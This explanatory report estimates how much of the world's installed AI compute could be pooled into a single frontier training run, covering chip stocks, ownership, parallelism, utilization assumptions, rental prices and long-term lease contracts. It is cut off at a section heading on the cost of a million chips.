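# Consolidating the World's Installed AI Compute into One Training Run

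## What consolidation means and the arithmetic behind it

AI chips are processors built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-center chip, that would match their peak computing speed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Those chips process chatbot queries, rank posts and advertisements, run experiments, and run jobs for thousands of cloud customers.

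Consolidation means reassigning chips that are already installed, and that have many owners and users, to one training run. A training run is the computation that sets or changes one model's parameters. The questions are whether a firm or a government could do this quickly, instead of ordering new chips, and what the run would yield.

The idea has some appeal because even very large training runs use a small part of the stock. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 5e26 is a 5 followed by 26 zeros.) At a plausible working speed, about 190,000 H100e, or 1.2% of the 16 million installed at the end of 2025, could do that much arithmetic in 100 days. The true record is probably higher by now, since training compute has grown about fivefold a year and developers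 disclose little about their closed models. A run five times the size would still leave 94% of that stock free.

Forum writers sometimes call this gap a "compute overhang". *Taboo "compute overhang"* says the best definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. It recommends avoiding the term or defining it at each use. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, for example, uses the term differently, to mean a training cluster's ability to run about a million copies of the model it has just trained.

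New chips take time to arrive, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger purchases mean a longer wait between starting a project and deploying its product. Installed chips already have buildings and power, but little of their time is free. Epoch AI reports that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in 2026, so consolidation would take chips away from work that someone is paying for.

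### Who does the gathering

A firm can reassign chips it already controls. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, probably used less than half of them. Management could decide internally to move the chips behind recommender systems to a training run. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of that serves outside customers under contract, so Google can reassign fewer chips than it owns.

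Developers could also free up compute for a large run from within their research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A firm could suspend that work for a few months, but engineers rely on some of it to decide how to set up the large run.

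A firm can also rent or buy capacity from others. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, around 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shows that very large blocks of compute can be transferred between users by contract, but it was an easy case because there was one seller and the facility was already built as a training cluster.

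Finally, a government can compel the owners to combine their compute. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much compute such a project could have. Most of the headline figure depends on chips the project would still have to buy, but Berg and Ho separately estimated that merging existing resources would give it 4 to 5 times the compute of the largest single project and bring scaling forward by about a year. They examined the power supply in some detail but said they had passed over the difficulties of obtaining the chips.

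Compulsion is complicated because the owner and the user of compute are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that other companies own the vast majority of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use. A government that took over Microsoft's or Oracle's data centers would also be taking some of the compute OpenAI uses.

### How a model is trained

A large language model consists of layers, each made up mostly of large tables of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer transforms the tokens and passes the result to the next, and the final output is a probability for each possible next token.

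Training adjusts the parameters in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch, which is a sample of the training data, through all the layers (the forward pass) and compare the predictions with the actual next tokens. They then work back from the last layer to the first (the backward pass) to compute how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. These numbers, one per parameter, make up the gradient. The chips use the gradient to adjust all the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

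For scale, the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a language model for about 73 days, on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips at first and 1,536 after several days. Each training step covered about 64 million tokens before the expansion and 75 million after it.

Inference, running a trained model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass and doesn't change the parameters. When training on existing text, the chips can process a whole passage at once because all the tokens are known beforehand. In inference, each new token depends on the last, so the chips must fetch the parameters and the stored context from memory again for every token. A commenter under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gave the rule of thumb that arithmetic and the links between chips limit training, while memory and its bandwidth limit inference. Separate inference requests are also largely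 independent, so an operator that only serves users has less reason to pay for the fast network across thousands of chips that a training run would need.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The update then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing in this stage is inference, and the chips do less arithmetic per second than in pretraining.

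### Dividing one run among many chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, distinguish four ways to split the work. They argue that these are the only ones, because a single matrix multiplication can be split only by data or by width, and separate multiplications can be assigned to separate chips only by depth or by expert.

| Kind of parallelism | What each chip or group of chips takes | What travels between them |
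|---|---|---|
| Data | A share of the batch, with its own copy of the model | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor | A slice of the matrices within a layer | Partial results, at every layer in both passes |
| Pipeline | A group of layers | Each group's output, passed to the next |
| Expert | Some of the model's specialist subnetworks | Tokens' intermediate values, to and from their experts |

The last row applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many subnetworks. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this type, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

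In data parallelism, each group of chips processes different text and so computes a different gradient, but all groups must apply the same update. They therefore perform an all-reduce, an exchange in which the chips sum their gradients and each receives the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the minimum number of messages this requires for one parameter and N workers. It takes N − 1 messages before any worker can hold the complete sum and another N − 1 to send it to the others. The total is 2(N − 1) messages, or 2(N − 1)/N per worker, which is close to 2 when N is large. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model therefore has to receive about two trillion numbers per step, or 4 terabytes at two bytes each, and this amount is nearly the same with a hundred copies as with ten thousand.

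Pipeline parallelism causes idle time, because later groups of layers can't start until earlier ones pass on their output. To reduce it, engineers split the batch into m microbatches and feed them in one after another. With P groups of layers, the idle share in the simplest schedule is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m). A pipeline of 16 groups, as A.X K1 had, would be idle 94% of the time with a single microbatch and 19% with 64. Better schedules can remove almost all the idle time but use more memory.

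Tensor and expert traffic recurs at every layer, so engineers try to keep it on the fastest links. For its 72-chip racks, NVIDIA recommends keeping both kinds inside the rack and sending only the lighter gradient traffic between racks. *EngGPT2* (2026) used servers with four older A100 chips each and split the experts four ways so that this traffic mostly stayed within a server. A.X K1 used no tensor parallelism because each chip had enough memory without it. The best division depends on the machine, which complicates training on a fleet assembled from many kinds of machine.

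Layers and training steps must run in sequence, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it and each step needs the parameters that the previous step produced. Extra chips can make each step larger or faster, but they cannot work on step 1,001 before step 1,000 is done.

### The formula

The compute that goes into a run is a product of four terms:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

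For one million H100e at 1e15 FLOP/s each, 30% utilization and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), this gives

1,000,000 × 1e15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6e27 FLOP,

or about five times Grok 4.

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP for each parameter that a token uses, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. A budget of 2.6e27 FLOP would train a model with 10 trillion active parameters on about 43 trillion tokens. At 75 million tokens per step, as in A.X K1's run, training would take about 580,000 steps, one every 15 seconds.

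Peak speed depends on numerical precision. An H100 reaches about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the H100e by 8-bit speed where a chip supports it, so the 16-bit speed of a mixed fleet can't be calculated exactly from its H100e count. Berg and Ho assumed 8-bit training and 40% utilization in their calculation from project spending, which gives 2.7 times the answer that 16-bit training at 30% utilization would. Published estimates for the same number of chips can differ by that much because of these assumptions alone.

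Utilization, or MFU (model FLOP utilization), is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) computes it as the FLOP needed per token, times the tokens each chip processes per second, divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. An H100 training a 70-billion-parameter model at 714 tokens per second has a utilization of 30%, ignoring the small amount of extra computation for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. Waiting for data lowers utilization, and breakdowns and restarts also lower it when it is measured over a whole run.

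Reported values vary widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites 40% to 70% for frontier training, while EngGPT2's developers reached a sustained peak of about 31%. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining, partly because they were considering Nvidia's H800s, which have slower memory and links than H100s. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests that outsiders don't know this number well. Thirty percent is thus a moderate assumption for pretraining on a well-built cluster and a generous one for reinforcement learning. At 10%, the million chips would deliver under 9e26 FLOP.

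The number of seconds assumes a 100-day run, a convention that a determined project could stretch. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect runs longer than about nine months to be sub-optimal, so stretching the run would add a factor of 2.7 at most.

### What would have to hold

Sixteen million H100e would give 4.1e28 FLOP on the same assumptions. The organizer would have to find out where the chips are and who is using them, then get them through reassignment, contract or legal compulsion, at home and possibly abroad.

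The most doubtful assumption in the simple multiplication is that the chips will keep up their utilization when working together. Using deliberately optimistic assumptions, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month run with current technology, data movement begins to cut utilization significantly above about 1e28 FLOP. Published measurements stop far below that scale. The largest entry in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, used 10,240 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Nvidia has reported 98.2% scaling efficiency from 4,096 to 12,288 chips (*Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026)), which is encouraging, but those chips were new, identical and in one cluster.

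A consolidated run needs enough network capacity inside each site, and a way to use millions of chips without making batches so large that enlarging them further barely reduces the number of training steps. Its sites must either exchange gradients over long distances at every step or train well while synchronizing rarely. Chips of different generations and makers have to share the work without the slow ones delaying the rest, and chips on networks too weak for training need to be used for something else, such as generating rollouts. The whole system has to be running soon enough that buying new chips would not have been quicker, and the resulting model has to be worth the loss of the services that were stopped to free up chips.

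## How much compute is installed, and who owns and uses it

Most chipmakers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so the figure of 16 million H100e is inferred from their accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using managers' comments on earnings, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. At about $28,000 per H100 in 2024, each billion dollars of H100 revenue implies about 35,000 chips.

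Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so the model's net error is a little under a million H100e, which is small next to the total.

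The evidence for other manufacturers is weaker. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments to Broadcom and divides by a price per chip derived from production costs. It relies on analysts' counts for Huawei, and on a company disclosure and the size of known data centers for Amazon's Trainium chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. The database leaves out some smaller chipmakers, which makes the total too low, and doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes it too high. Neither should change the total much, since the stock has grown so fast that old chips are a small part of it.

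### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100e covers chips sold by the end of 2025, but a sold chip may still be in a server factory or a half-finished data center. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. The total lag may be longer than the installation time because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chip. If the total lag is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the figure is 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a lag of 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a median of about one, in a later model of OpenAI's fleet. This supports the 16 million figure but doesn't rule out 12 million.

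Published totals are also easy to misread because sales add about 4 million H100e each quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave "more than 15 million" in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 17.1 million. A one-quarter difference in cutoff dates would account for most of the gap between these totals and 20 million.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Buyers had about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so they had about 31 million by mid-2026. If chips take a quarter to come online, those 31 million would have been running by the end of September 2026.

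Growth has slowed somewhat. Total capacity had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that some of the recent slowing may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by July 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*).

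### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, and Meta had 2.3 million H100e. The other 29%, or nearly 6 million H100e on the sold count, belongs to others, including xAI, specialist cloud companies like CoreWeave, and Chinese firms. An organizer could therefore reach most of the compute by dealing with five owners, but the rest is much more scattered.

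Use looks different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
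| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the total if 16 million are operating but 51% if 12 million are. So these five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, but that depends on the installation lag.

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI converted this to chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million calculated from power capacity. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000. Anthropic's estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor,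 told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is not known how their parent companies divide up their chips.

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. So even the largest developer had less than a million H100 equivalents it could move to a large training run without cutting service.

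Less is known about the other 10 million or so operating H100e. Epoch AI names recommender systems, smaller language-model developers, companies serving openly released models, and models for images, audio and biology as likely users, but has not attempted a full breakdown. An organizer would have to get most of its chips from this group.

### Ownership, control and use

A company whose model runs on a chip does not always control the chip. OpenAI decides what to run on the compute it rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. But Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that Microsoft owns and controls. This may take up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI can't switch those chips to research.

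Anthropic has a similar arrangement, but the accounting is different. It pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer its models to their cloud customers, which came to roughly 10% of its total in 2025. Epoch AI therefore counts those chips as Anthropic's, though Anthropic may not be able to move them to other work.

Google is the main example of an owner that uses much of its own compute, but DeepMind's 1.6 million H100e are only about 40% of the 4 million that Google had running. Anthropic rents some of the rest. Those rented chips count toward Google's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use, so adding owners' shares to users' shares would count them twice.

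### Makers and generations

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the total. Google and Amazon supplied much of the remainder. Huawei's share is small, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

By mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up 50% of the stock's peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Li's findings. The rest came from Hoppers, older Nvidia chips, several generations of TPU, Trainium and others. The number of physical chips is well below the H100e count, because a Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks counts for about 2.5 H100e and Google's TPU v7 for 2.3, although Amazon's Trainium2 counts for only about 0.66.

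### Countries

More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to Epoch AI estimates in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. In an older Epoch AI dataset that covers only large clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the compute in May 2025 and China had 15%.

Estimates for China are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two made by colleagues who didn't share their numbers until both had finished. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity and got 2.7 million H100e. The other started from workloads and got 2.8 million. Their agreement is limited evidence for the total, because the second colleague identified workloads for only about 558,000 H100e and multiplied by five, assuming that 20% of the fleet is active at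 any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a third figure, a projection by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops (2.6e21 FLOP/s) in 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and half as many if it refers to 8-bit. So China can probably use two to three million H100e, though some of those chips are in other countries.

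### Sites and power

The computing capacity of the largest known AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, the xAI data center that Anthropic now rents, with 100,000 H100e. By November 2026 it was xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

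Even the largest campuses hold a small share of the world's AI compute. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, one of the largest at the end of 2025, had about 470,000 H100e, or 3% of the 16 million then running. Even if every chip had been on a campus that size, a single training run using all of them would have had to connect 34 campuses. Colossus 2 has about 5% of the newer count of 31 million H100e, so compute is becoming more concentrated, but slowly.

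Most sites are much smaller, and many are missing from public lists. The sites Epoch AI tracked had 5.2 million H100e operating, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold through 2025 (Cottier 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*). By September 2026, Epoch AI tracked 86 sites with 44% of global AI compute, an average of about 0.5% each (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Huawei's Horinger site in China has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100e.

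Cluster size falls off quickly in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts Nvidia chips in named clusters. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hoppers, followed by Tesla's Cortex with about 66,000, Meta's clusters with 49,152, a CoreWeave cluster with 42,000, and two of about 24,000 each. The index finds only 100,128 Blackwell chips in running racks that pair them with Nvidia's Grace processors, and describes most of the rest as still to come. These low counts are better evidence that owners don't disclose their clusters than that chips are idle and the operating stock is far below 16 million. The index also finds just 461,000 running Hoppers out of the 4 million Nvidia shipped, although customers have had most of those 4 million for over a year.

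A consolidated run would not have to wait for power as long as the chips stay where they are. The 15 million H100e in the January 2026 count would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, because of servers, networking and cooling. At that ratio, 16 million H100e need about 21 gigawatts. The chips' owners have already secured that power, but it is spread across many sites. The New Carlisle campus had about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026, so moving all the chips to one location would take a site with nearly 20 times its supply. The organizer would have to connect the existing sites by network instead.

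### The upper bound

The formula for training compute gives an upper limit for each of these fleets. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 100 days and 30% utilization, with every chip taking part and no losses from joining the sites.

| Fleet | H100e | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating at end of 2025, one-quarter lag (reference case) | 16 million | 4.1e28 FLOP | 83 |
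| Operating at end of 2025, two-quarter lag | 12 million | 3.1e28 FLOP | 62 |
| Sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 8.0e28 FLOP | 161 |
| United States, at 70% of the reference case | 11.2 million | 2.9e28 FLOP | 58 |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 1.6e28 FLOP | 32 |
| Google's operating chips, end of 2025 | 4 million | 1.0e28 FLOP | 21 |
| Colossus 2 alone, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 3.9e27 FLOP | 8 |

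The choice of lag changes the estimate for the end of 2025 by 25%, and the estimate nearly doubles nine months later. The million-chip run in the earlier example needs only two-thirds of the compute now at a single site, Colossus 2. Gathering the world's chips therefore makes sense only for a run well beyond 4e27 FLOP, or for an organizer that can't get access to one of the largest sites.

### What an H100e count leaves out

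Rating chips by their 8-bit speed usually makes little difference, because most would get about the same rating in 16-bit arithmetic. However, it leaves out 4-bit speed, an advantage of newer chips in inference.

Memory is a bigger omission. The inference index behind Li's figures accounts for memory size and bandwidth, links between chips, and low-precision arithmetic. It rates the GB300, one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, at eight times an H200, a much larger ratio than that of their peak speeds. The index models only one kind of work, with very long stored contexts, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed. Even so, the GB300 would remain well ahead of the H200.

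Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for this kind of inference in mid-2026, but only 50% of its peak FLOP/s. If the organizer took only the other chips, it would get half of the total FLOP/s while removing about 27% of the inference capacity. However, many of those older chips may be hard to use together, and H100e doesn't reflect this because it leaves out networking. A chip in an eight-chip server on an ordinary data-center network gets the same H100e rating per unit of peak speed as one in a purpose-built training cluster.

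## Reassigning and renting chips: what a firm could do by contract

A firm can get chips most quickly by reassigning those it already runs. Anthropic told investors that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips from serving customers to training without negotiating with anyone.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives the best recent figures for how a developer divides its compute. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free access. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, up to 44% went to paying customers. OpenAI's split for 2025 was closer to half and half.

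Google and Meta also need compute for their other businesses. The half of Google's machine-learning compute that goes to its cloud includes capacity for its own enterprise Gemini products, so outside tenants don't hold all of it. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half its compute for recommender systems, but Epoch AI thinks the balance may since have shifted towards frontier AI. Meta has no tenants on those recommender chips, but it uses them to select the advertisements that fund the rest of the company.

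### What stops when the chips move

If Anthropic shut down Claude for every outside user, its compute for everything else would rise by at most half, from 66% of the total to 100%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so a 100-day shutdown would cost about $18 billion in sales. It would also stop customers' systems that rely on Claude. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, much of it on writing software and handling office work (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). Some would switch to a competitor and stay there.

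Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If extra chips were available, renting them at two or three times the going price would therefore cost it less than taking chips from an average paying customer. The first chips it reassigned would lose it less revenue than average, since free users bring in no direct revenue and some paying users bring in little for the compute they use.

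Suspending research would free more chips, and no customer would notice. Anthropic probably had 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its chips were divided in the same proportions as its spending, this would free two-thirds of them, or nearly 800,000. But the firm would give up most of its experiments for 100 days, including those needed for its next model, and its engineers would be unable to use Claude. A firm might accept this if it expected the big run to be worth much more than its other projects. It would still have less than a million H100e for the run, and would have to get more from someone else.

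### Renting what is free

Very little compute was available to rent in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By then providers had sold out of every type of chip for on-demand rental, which is by the hour without a long commitment. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none.

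Prices kept rising after that, by amounts that varied with the chip and the type of rental. Between January and September, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to market data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The spot market, where customers rent at the price of the day, is especially volatile. Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in about six weeks in the spring. The H100 reached $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month (정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). By mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

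None of these figures measures idle capacity directly. Providers of on-demand chips rarely change their prices, so SemiAnalysis treats the share of chips rented out as a better sign of demand, and that share was close to its maximum. But some rented chips may be idle. Tenants kept their on-demand chips even as prices rose, because they didn't expect to get them back if they gave them up, and some sublet parts of their clusters. Existing leases may include a fair amount of unused capacity, but an organizer would have to find it tenant by tenant.

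In China, buyers willing to pay more than the going rent have still been unable to find chips. In early September a customer offered up to 100,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip H100 server on a three-month lease and found no supplier, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. The highest rent in the Delta was still below 90,000 yuan later that month.

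The rental market loosened slightly in November, when a US rule stopped Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers and operators in Southeast Asia began looking for other customers. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) reports that the US rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, or roughly $3 per H100e-hour. Nvidia has also reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, with existing leases exempt (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Both restrictions make renting easier for an American organizer and much harder for a Chinese one.

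### Buying out other tenants

Most rented capacity is under contracts of six months or more. In the largest deals, AI developers reserve whole clusters for four or five years, typically of 24,000 to 48,000 Blackwell chips or more. Developers often renew older leases when they expire, so those chips don't return to the market. An organizer who wants chips before a lease ends has to persuade the tenant to give them up.

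Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard this could be. The table gives some of its supply contracts, as summarized by Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent, on five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
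| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | After a similar breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |

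Much of this capacity doesn't exist yet, so these sums overstate the number of installed chips they cover.

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay, which means the tenant owes a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. If Anthropic's spending falls short, it "must pay Google the difference", according to the draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80% of the $518 billion in that draft was either non-cancelable or owed regardless of use. Take-or-pay helps a firm that wants to move its own rented chips to training, because the move adds nothing to its rent. But it makes the chips harder for an outside buyer to get, because the tenant would still owe rent after giving them up. The buyer has to cover that rent and also replace what the tenant was earning with the chips. The supplier may also need to agree to the transfer.

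Availability guarantees stop an owner from quietly borrowing its tenants' chips. If Nscale took back Anthropic's chips for 100 days, it would miss the guaranteed availability, and Anthropic could cancel a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Another buyer could then persuade it to cancel Anthropic's lease, but would have to wait three months for the chips. If the new lease had the same clause, SpaceX could give notice on the first day of a 100-day run and take the chips back ten days before the run finished. An organizer would therefore want a lease with a fixed term that covers the whole run, even if it cost more.

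### Taking over a whole site

In early May 2026, Anthropic made its deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for Colossus 1, a site with more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Later that month it added part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). So the parties expected the transfer to take about two months.

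That is fast, but Colossus 1 was unusually easy to vacate. SpaceX was already moving its own training to Colossus 2 and described the deal as a way to make money from "unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk had also said his company didn't need all of it. Most owners of large clusters don't have a newer one to move to. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers, so the deal doesn't show that a new tenant could quickly start a large training run there.

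The price per chip has to be estimated. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a later version of the prospectus that puts the total at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 of them. If the other 105,000 or so are Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, each equal to about 2.5 H100e, the total is around 560,000 H100e. At $1.25 billion a month, that is about $3.05 per H100e-hour, 30% more than the one-year H100 price in March. Epoch AI also suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

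Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion over three years. By October, Anthropic's commitment had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google for a reported $920 million a month (Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*) and to the AI developer Reflection AI. Anyone who wanted all of SpaceX's chips would now have to deal with at least three tenants as well as SpaceX's own AI division.

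Training in someone else's data center is already normal. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas, which runs on Oracle's cloud, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). An owner may still refuse to rent because it needs the chips or competes with the tenant. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic tells investors that its dependence on them is a risk. However, SpaceX and Google have both rented chips to competitors.

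### Buying the owner

A firm could also buy a company that owns chips, such as a specialist cloud. This would probably be the slowest option, since a large acquisition needs approval from shareholders and often from competition authorities. It also wouldn't free many chips immediately, because the buyer ordinarily takes on the company's existing customer contracts. Specialist clouds borrow against these contracts. Nebius, for example, raised about $775 million in July 2026 against its installed chips and the payments its customers had contracted to make (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). A new owner who cut off these customers would owe them compensation and might also have to repay the lenders. An acquisition would mainly free chips that the company uses itself or whose leases are about to end.

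### The cost of a million chips

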